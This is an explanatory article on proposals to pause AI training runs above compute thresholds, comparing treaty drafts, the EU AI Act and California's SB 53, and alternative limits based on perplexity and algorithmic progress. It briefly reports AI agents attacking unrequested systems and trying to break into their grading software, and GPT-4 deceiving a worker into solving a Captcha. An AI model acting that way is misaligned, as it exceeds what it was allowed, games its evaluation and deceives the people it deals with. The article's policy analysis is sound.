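# Pausing AI training runs above a compute threshold

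## What would be paused, and who has proposed it?

Proposals to pause AI training runs above a compute threshold would have governments, or AI companies acting together, forbid anyone to train a model with more than a stated amount of computation. Supporters fear that developers are building AI systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. They target the largest runs because these have produced the most capable general-purpose models. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Campaigners and researchers have since drafted treaties with limits between 10^24 and 10^27 arithmetic operations, but no government has adopted one.

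Most of these drafts combine two kinds of limit. A compute cap is the amount of compute above which a training run is illegal. An oversight threshold is lower, and a developer may exceed it but must report the run, obtain a licence or admit inspectors. The compute figures in existing laws are oversight thresholds and do not make any training run illegal by themselves.

### Counting the compute in a training run

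A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the whole process of fitting those numbers to data. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly towards values that would have predicted better. In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software makes whatever led to success more likely.

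The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, whereas the speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second. For pre-training, a simple approximation gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a plain origin. Predicting one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

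C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate the same model's training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt, and their paper includes a full draft treaty. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

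A treaty needs more precise definitions than a rule of thumb does. Scher and colleagues count any computation that optimises a model's parameters as training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They count either the operations actually performed or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot reduce the total by switching to a lower-precision number format. They treat all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which has a separate, lower limit. Without that clause, a company could continue training an old model.

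### The 2023 letter and PauseAI's definition

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. It did not call for a pause on AI development in general. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

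The letter contains no FLOP figure and does not define "more powerful". Nine days later, *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) responded to the complaint that the phrase was unclear. It said that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not specify the threshold.

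Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little.

The campaign group PauseAI proposes pausing the training of general AI models more powerful than GPT-4. The October 2024 version of its proposal includes any general model that has more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities (PauseAI, 2024). The pause has no end date, and training could resume only when someone can guarantee safety, which PauseAI accepts may never happen. The group also wants an international agency to approve training runs above a much lower threshold, and suggests a billion parameters. The proposal excludes narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

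OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports outside estimates that GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By those estimates, PauseAI's compute threshold is somewhat below what GPT-4 used, so a company that repeated the GPT-4 training run would break the rule without building anything more powerful.

In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) dropped the comparison with GPT-4 from its proposal. It kept both numerical limits, 10^12 parameters and 10^25 FLOP, but replaced the vague test of capability with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about that. The change matters for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which is under both numerical limits but scored 88.5% on the exam by DeepSeek's own report, so only the capability test covers it. By April 2026, the proposal also applied to deployment,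 and would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe (PauseAI, 2026).

### The numerical caps

Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed an early draft of a global cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. They set a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they were following safety rules. Both figures were starting points for member states to review at least once a year. Besides training, states would have had to prohibit the deployment, possession and use of any system above the moratorium threshold. GPT-4 had taken more than ten times that much compute, so the treaty as drafted would have outlawed a product already on sale.

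Later proposals mostly confined the ban to new training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four specify a compute threshold. These are the MIRI draft; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and several co-authors; *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues. The last focuses more on the mechanisms of a pause, such as chip registries and limits built into hardware, than on the threshold. It describes 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite and that triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who also co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, later listed it as a strict cap.

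| Proposal | Cap (training forbidden above) | Oversight threshold (training allowed, with conditions, above) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| PauseAI, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP, or either of two other tests | 1 billion parameters, as an example |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | none given |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP |
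| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and Miotti contributed to proposals at both ends. MIRI's researchers estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same prices, a run of 10^27 would cost about a billion. The lowest cap would therefore restrict start-ups and well-funded university groups, while the highest would affect only a few of the richest companies and states, so it is a little misleading to speak of a single proposal to pause large training runs. Proposals with the same threshold can differ too. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would require licences from 10^25 FLOP, whereas PauseAI would stop training at that point.

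*A Narrow Path* would also limit computing speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20. A cluster running continuously at 10^19 FLOP per second would take about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a speed limit would slow down a developer who tried to exceed the limit on total compute.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the dangerous model already exists. They use compute instead because a developer can estimate FLOP in advance and inspectors can check the estimate.

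MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, which MIRI's treaty defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scaling laws, the best-known forecasting tool, relate pre-training compute to how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Forecasting a model's real abilities also requires knowing how prediction relates to performance, which is hard to establish. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore calls the cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods and data available when the treaty takes effect, is too little for anyone to build a superintelligence.

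Given that uncertainty, they err towards a low threshold, and compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. They are also cautious because AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, which suggested that frontier models were already close to some dangerous abilities. Another of their reasons is that a treaty would take perhaps one or two years to come into force, during which the compute needed for any given ability would keep falling.

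Some existing models were trained with more compute than the resulting cap would allow, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They cite a precedent from arms control, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships they had already built.

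The post-training limit of 10^23 exists because of those older models. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, so nobody can stop people from running them, but a treaty could still prevent large modifications. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 is about what 16 H100s can do in a week, more than a hobbyist would use by accident. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty body could exempt safe activities, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the cap.

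This is a good argument for a low cap if one shares MIRI's view of the danger, but it isn't a reason to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. MIRI calls the number its best guess and expects others to revise it.

### Why stop only the largest runs?

Supporters of a narrow halt emphasise that it would disrupt little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute said that it would affect a very small pool of companies and that systems already on the market could stay in use. Scher and colleagues likewise want people to keep the benefits of today's models while governments stop the training of stronger ones. The number of companies affected depends on the cap and the date, though. MIRI reports that about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025, a level that only GPT-4 had reached two years earlier.

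The larger benefit of a pause is supposed to be time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that a halt would bind, objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the time. He writes that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learn about the alignment of powerful AI (making it reliably pursue what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

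The Future of Life Institute had said how the time should be used, and much of the work did not depend on having powerful models to study. It wanted labs and outside experts to write shared safety protocols under independent audit. It wanted policymakers to set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, settle who is liable for harm and fund safety research. Its staff conceded that this would take longer than six months and hoped that a pause would create the political will for the rest. Existing models also offered something to study. The institute cited a test in which GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a human worker into solving a Captcha for it. But one such episode is little to base a research programme on, and Amodei is probably right that six months of alignment research in 2023 would have taught little. His objection is much weaker against the institutional work, since a register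 of large computing clusters, for example, can be set up without advanced AI.

Waiting until the models are worth studying is also risky. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the running of that system as well as the training of new ones. They add that chips keep spreading in the meantime, which makes any later agreement harder to check. Amodei in effect replies that today's models are informative and not yet catastrophic, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The two sides disagree partly about how long models will stay informative without being catastrophic, which neither can measure.

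### From pausing to pacing

No pause took place, and companies went on to train larger models. By 2025 the Future of Life Institute was instead gathering signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. That statement does not set a compute threshold.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that their employers could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, with or without a halt to training.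 They said the world lacked the means to slow down, and did not yet ask anyone to do so. More than three years earlier, the open letter had asked policymakers to start tracking large computing clusters.

Amodei went further in his September essay. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and he immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress,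 and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training, but would take enough time to align and safeguard each model and to let outsiders confirm that they had.

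## Is training compute a good measure of danger?

A compute threshold makes sense only if the training runs above it are more dangerous than the runs below it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that this is roughly true, and that compute is much easier to measure than anything that tracks danger better. Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had in mind laws that require developers to report and test their models. It is less clear whether their argument also supports a ban.

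### The case for compute

Large training runs need thousands of chips and a budget in the millions, so developers have a good estimate of the compute before training starts. Outsiders can check the estimate without seeing the model, its code or its data, because the total depends on how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. One Nvidia A100 chip performs at most 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer could make a model do badly on a particular test without making it much less capable, whereas using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

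Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a threshold can spare small developers. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million in 2024, and for 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million. Few universities or start-ups would have spent close to the higher amount on a run.

Training compute is linked to danger through several steps. Models trained with more compute have predicted text better, models that predict text better have usually done better at useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals. Each step is only a correlation. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, and some abilities appeared suddenly while prediction improved gradually. The harm also depends on factors unrelated to the training run, such as who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.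 Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

### From a filter to a ban

They therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter. A regulator would use it to pick out the few models that deserve attention, then test what those models can do before deciding which safeguards to require. Some precautions could apply from the start, provided the developer could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

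The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, which the state can then check. Exceeding either threshold triggers oversight. Recommendations that California published in November 2026 would go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

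Wrongly flagging a harmless model does more damage when the threshold marks a ban. If the threshold is only a filter, the developer pays for some tests and then carries on, but a cap prevents the model from being trained, so nobody can run the tests that would have shown it was harmless. Heim and Koessler hold that a crude measure should trigger only cheap and provisional requirements, and that stricter requirements generally call for higher thresholds. MIRI's draft treaty instead combines a ban with one of the lowest thresholds anyone has proposed.

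The answer depends mainly on whether testing would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, as MIRI fears. If it would, a crude measure available before training is more useful than a precise one available afterwards. Otherwise, a cap would block many harmless models to stop a few dangerous ones, and regulators would never learn which of the blocked models were dangerous.

### What counts towards the total?

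When the EU drafted its AI law, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, so counting the rest made little difference. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, worked with policy writers from Google DeepMind to analyze how this had changed.

Reinforcement learning has caused much of the change. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3. This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

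These results are a problem for Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute, which they made partly because fine-tuning then used about 1% as much. By that rule, R1-Zero and the much weaker base model have the same total. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would work better. A fifth of DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about 6.6 × 10^23, more than six times what MIRI would allow for further training of an existing model.

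Other compute never passes through the finished model at all. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Microsoft's phi-4 is an extreme example and shows how much the definition can matter. It has 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft trained it on about 9.8 trillion tokens, so the usual approximation gives:

C ≈ 6 × (14 × 10^9) × (9.8 × 10^12) ≈ 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP

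Pre-training phi-4 took about 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below a cap of 10^24. But GPT-4o generated much of the training data, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about 25% as much compute as the pre-training. Including it brings the total to 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the cap. The cap would therefore forbid phi-4 if compute were counted as in the EU AI Act, which includes the generation of synthetic data, but permit it if compute were counted as in President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, which did not.

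Neither total includes the compute that OpenAI spent on training GPT-4o. The same problem arises with distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to copy the internal outputs of a larger "teacher". An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the training compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models in a similar way. A regulator who ignores the teacher's compute will underestimate the student, but counting all of it would push even a tiny student over the cap. There doesn't seem to be a clean way to count it, and a ban needs one more than a reporting rule does, because a company whose product is illegal has a strong reason to dispute the count.

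A limit on training compute doesn't cover improvements that come from how a model is used, however carefully a regulator defines the total. Part of o1's improvement came from using more compute to reason for longer before answering. OpenAI's later model o3 scores considerably higher with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

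Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds, because the developers that use the most compute will probably continue to produce the most capable models. That is enough reason to use compute to choose which models to examine, but it is a weaker basis for deciding which ones developers may train.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The figure appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, which also includes Anthropic's record of pre-training loss. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that was relayed in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,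 2026).

Some of the world's most capable models were below California's threshold. They would also have been legal under the two proposed caps of 10^27. Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so nobody outside the company can tell how many would have exceeded a cap of 10^25.

Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" also leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have exceeded 10^26, and he supposes 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. He was replying to backslashN, who had called the disclosure bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, which seems right. The disclosure shows that a very capable model can take less compute than outsiders had assumed, though not that capability has stopped rising with compute within one company. It also shows that outsiders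 couldn't work out the true figure until the company published it. Inspectors with access to the chips could have done better, but none had that access.

McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures.

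He also said that reliance on the 10^26 line had left the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face outside the law's scope. The evidence for this claim is thinner. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But a reporting threshold can depend on how much harm an incident did as well as on the size of the model. If harm was the reason, lowering the compute figure would not have made the hack reportable. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

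David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure would burden smaller developers and so give richer laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He said that 10^25 is a hundred times less than the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models. Anthropic's disclosure, four days later, suggests that this overstates the gap for at least some of those models. His point about cost has some merit, though a developer that can spend several million dollars on a single training run can probably afford to file reports. His objection would matter much more if 10^25 were a cap.

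### Limiting perplexity instead

If developers keep getting more out of each FLOP, a regulator could limit a result of training instead of the compute used. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and stop at each limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

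Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of T tokens, the tester records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_T), and perplexity = e^L

L is the pre-training loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, L would be about 0.69 and the perplexity would be 2. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured its models on code kept out of their training data. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of roughly 40% for the correct token. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, a typical probability of about 50%, though he writes that he does not know what they will be.

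A perplexity limit, unlike a compute cap, still limits how good a model can get when training becomes more efficient. Suppose a company discovers a method that reaches the same loss with half the compute. It could legally use the saved compute to train a better model under a compute cap, but a perplexity limit would make it stop at the same loss as before, so the method would only save it money. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because efficiency gains appear to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

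A perplexity limit lacks some of the advantages of a compute limit, though. A developer can forecast the perplexity a planned run will reach but has to measure it to be sure. An inspector can't work it out from the number of chips in a building and needs access to the model.

### How far would a perplexity limit hold?

Perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies because each developer cuts text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to predict on average, so Anthropic's perplexity per token comes out lower even if the two companies' models predict the text equally well. Anthropic's models would therefore reach a common limit sooner. An outside body could probably fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the result by the number of characters.

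Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem because it can make a model much more capable without changing the pre-training loss. Kaplan's comparison of models on AECI, a capability index, shows this. The figures are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's essay.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
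| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models whose parameters are public, the best models at a given perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the leading open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that one can simply assume this. Companies under a limit would put more effort into the methods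 that remained legal, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

Kaplan warns that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning. That shift might be dangerous, because this kind of training has alignment problems of its own, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A narrow limit could thus change how companies build powerful models without stopping them.

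Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give any token containing a Z zero probability, so a single such token in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but there may be subtler ones. Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, such as when a company has reasons besides the limit to train its model to predict several tokens at a time.

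Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, support a simple version of the proposal in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher, but they see this as a reason to add further limits. A first standard would let companies and auditors find and close its gaps, and Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice the worst cheating. They would also want to limit the development of better pre-training methods, so that unused improvements do not pile up.

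Their reply is convincing if the limit really is a first step, but less so if governments or companies treat it as sufficient. Larsen and colleagues mention this risk but think the benefit of having any standard outweighs it. Kaplan would track several things together, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Compute could still be useful alongside these measures, because an inspector can count the FLOP a company spends on reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not reflect. A company that found a way to do reinforcement learning with much less compute would escape both a compute limit and a perplexity limit.

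## What does algorithmic progress do to a fixed threshold?

A cap of 10^24 FLOP permits the same amount of computation every year, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of it. Researchers keep track of this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year:

E = C × g^t

C is the run's compute in FLOP, g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and t is the number of years since the base year. If g is 6, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now will produce a model about as good as one trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP using today's methods.

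A fixed cap therefore delays a capability but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today. With g = 6, it will take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. The time until it fits under a cap of 10^24 is:

t = ln(10^25 / 10^24) / ln(6) ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

Each further factor of ten between the compute a capability requires and the cap adds another 15 months to the wait. If a capability takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, a developer would have to wait almost four years to train it legally under MIRI's cap of 10^24, but could train it immediately under the cap of 10^27 in *A Narrow Path*.

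### How fast does efficiency improve?

To estimate g, one has to compare models from different years, and few benchmarks last long enough for that. A test that was hard for GPT-2 is far too easy for GPT-5. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. They gave every model a capability k, and every benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a, and supposed that:

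score = σ(a × (k − d)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, for which the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

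With all the models on one scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. They describe this as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, estimates about 3.5-fold a year.

The sixfold figure is rough. Even the growth in frontier capability, which doesn't depend on compute estimates, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. A single score for overall capability also doesn't show specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. If companies increasingly train for the skills that benchmarks test, some of the measured efficiency gain will apply to a narrower range of skills than it appears to.

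An analysis on the forum LessWrong estimates a much higher rate, about 60-fold a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The author took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, found the models that reached each score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the falling compute for each score. A weighted average of the lines gives a gain of 57-fold a year, but the median is only 16-fold, and individual lines range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The author is not fully convinced by the 60-fold estimate and expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

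Part of the dispute is about what such figures measure. If a company wastes compute on a badly designed training run, the next company can match its model with far less, which looks like rapid progress even if the best methods have hardly changed. A critic on LessWrong suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for most of the estimated gain. When the author left them out, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, because developers tune newer models more closely to popular benchmarks and because part of reasoning models' scores comes from using more compute when they answer. But the critic's forecast for one level of capability implied a 13-fold gain in a year, not far from the 16-fold median.

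| Yearly gain (g) | Where the figure comes from | FLOP needed after one year | Time to fit under 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 2.9 × 10^24 | 22 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 | LessWrong analysis, median | 6.3 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 | LessWrong analysis, weighted average, rounded | 1.7 × 10^23 | 7 months |

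All four rows start from a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

The right row depends on what the cap is supposed to prevent. The faster catch-up rates are relevant to reproducing an existing model, because developers can train on its outputs and already know that the goal is achievable. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, describes how falling costs let more groups reproduce existing capabilities while also helping the largest investors push further ahead. A cap takes away much of the largest investors' advantage. The slower rate of progress at the frontier is probably the better guide for the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent, because nobody has built it yet and there is no stronger model to copy. A cap of 10^24 might therefore stop preventing new copies of today's best models within a year or so, but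 still hold back more advanced systems for longer.

### Would the rate hold under a cap?

All of these estimates come from years in which the largest training runs kept growing, and some methods are useful only in large runs. Tom Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, illustrates this with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Mixture of experts, the design that lets DeepSeek-V3 use only some of its parameters for each token, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold in a run of 10^25. If many methods are like this, researchers limited to 10^24 FLOP will miss some of them and get less out of others. But Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. Growth in scale would then account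 for only a small part of the progress they measure.

Experiments at very small scale do show slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining the published training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The gap between 1.9 and 6 may reflect scale, but it could also reflect post-training and everything that companies keep secret, which Patel and Han left out.

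Research also uses compute. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. A cap on training runs wouldn't slow research that much by itself, because it limits the size of each run, not the number of runs. A company with a growing stock of chips could run thousands of experiments just below the cap.

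AI-led research could push g the other way. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on its capability index had improved 1.9 times as fast since that date. METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the speed-up, though it cited no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers.

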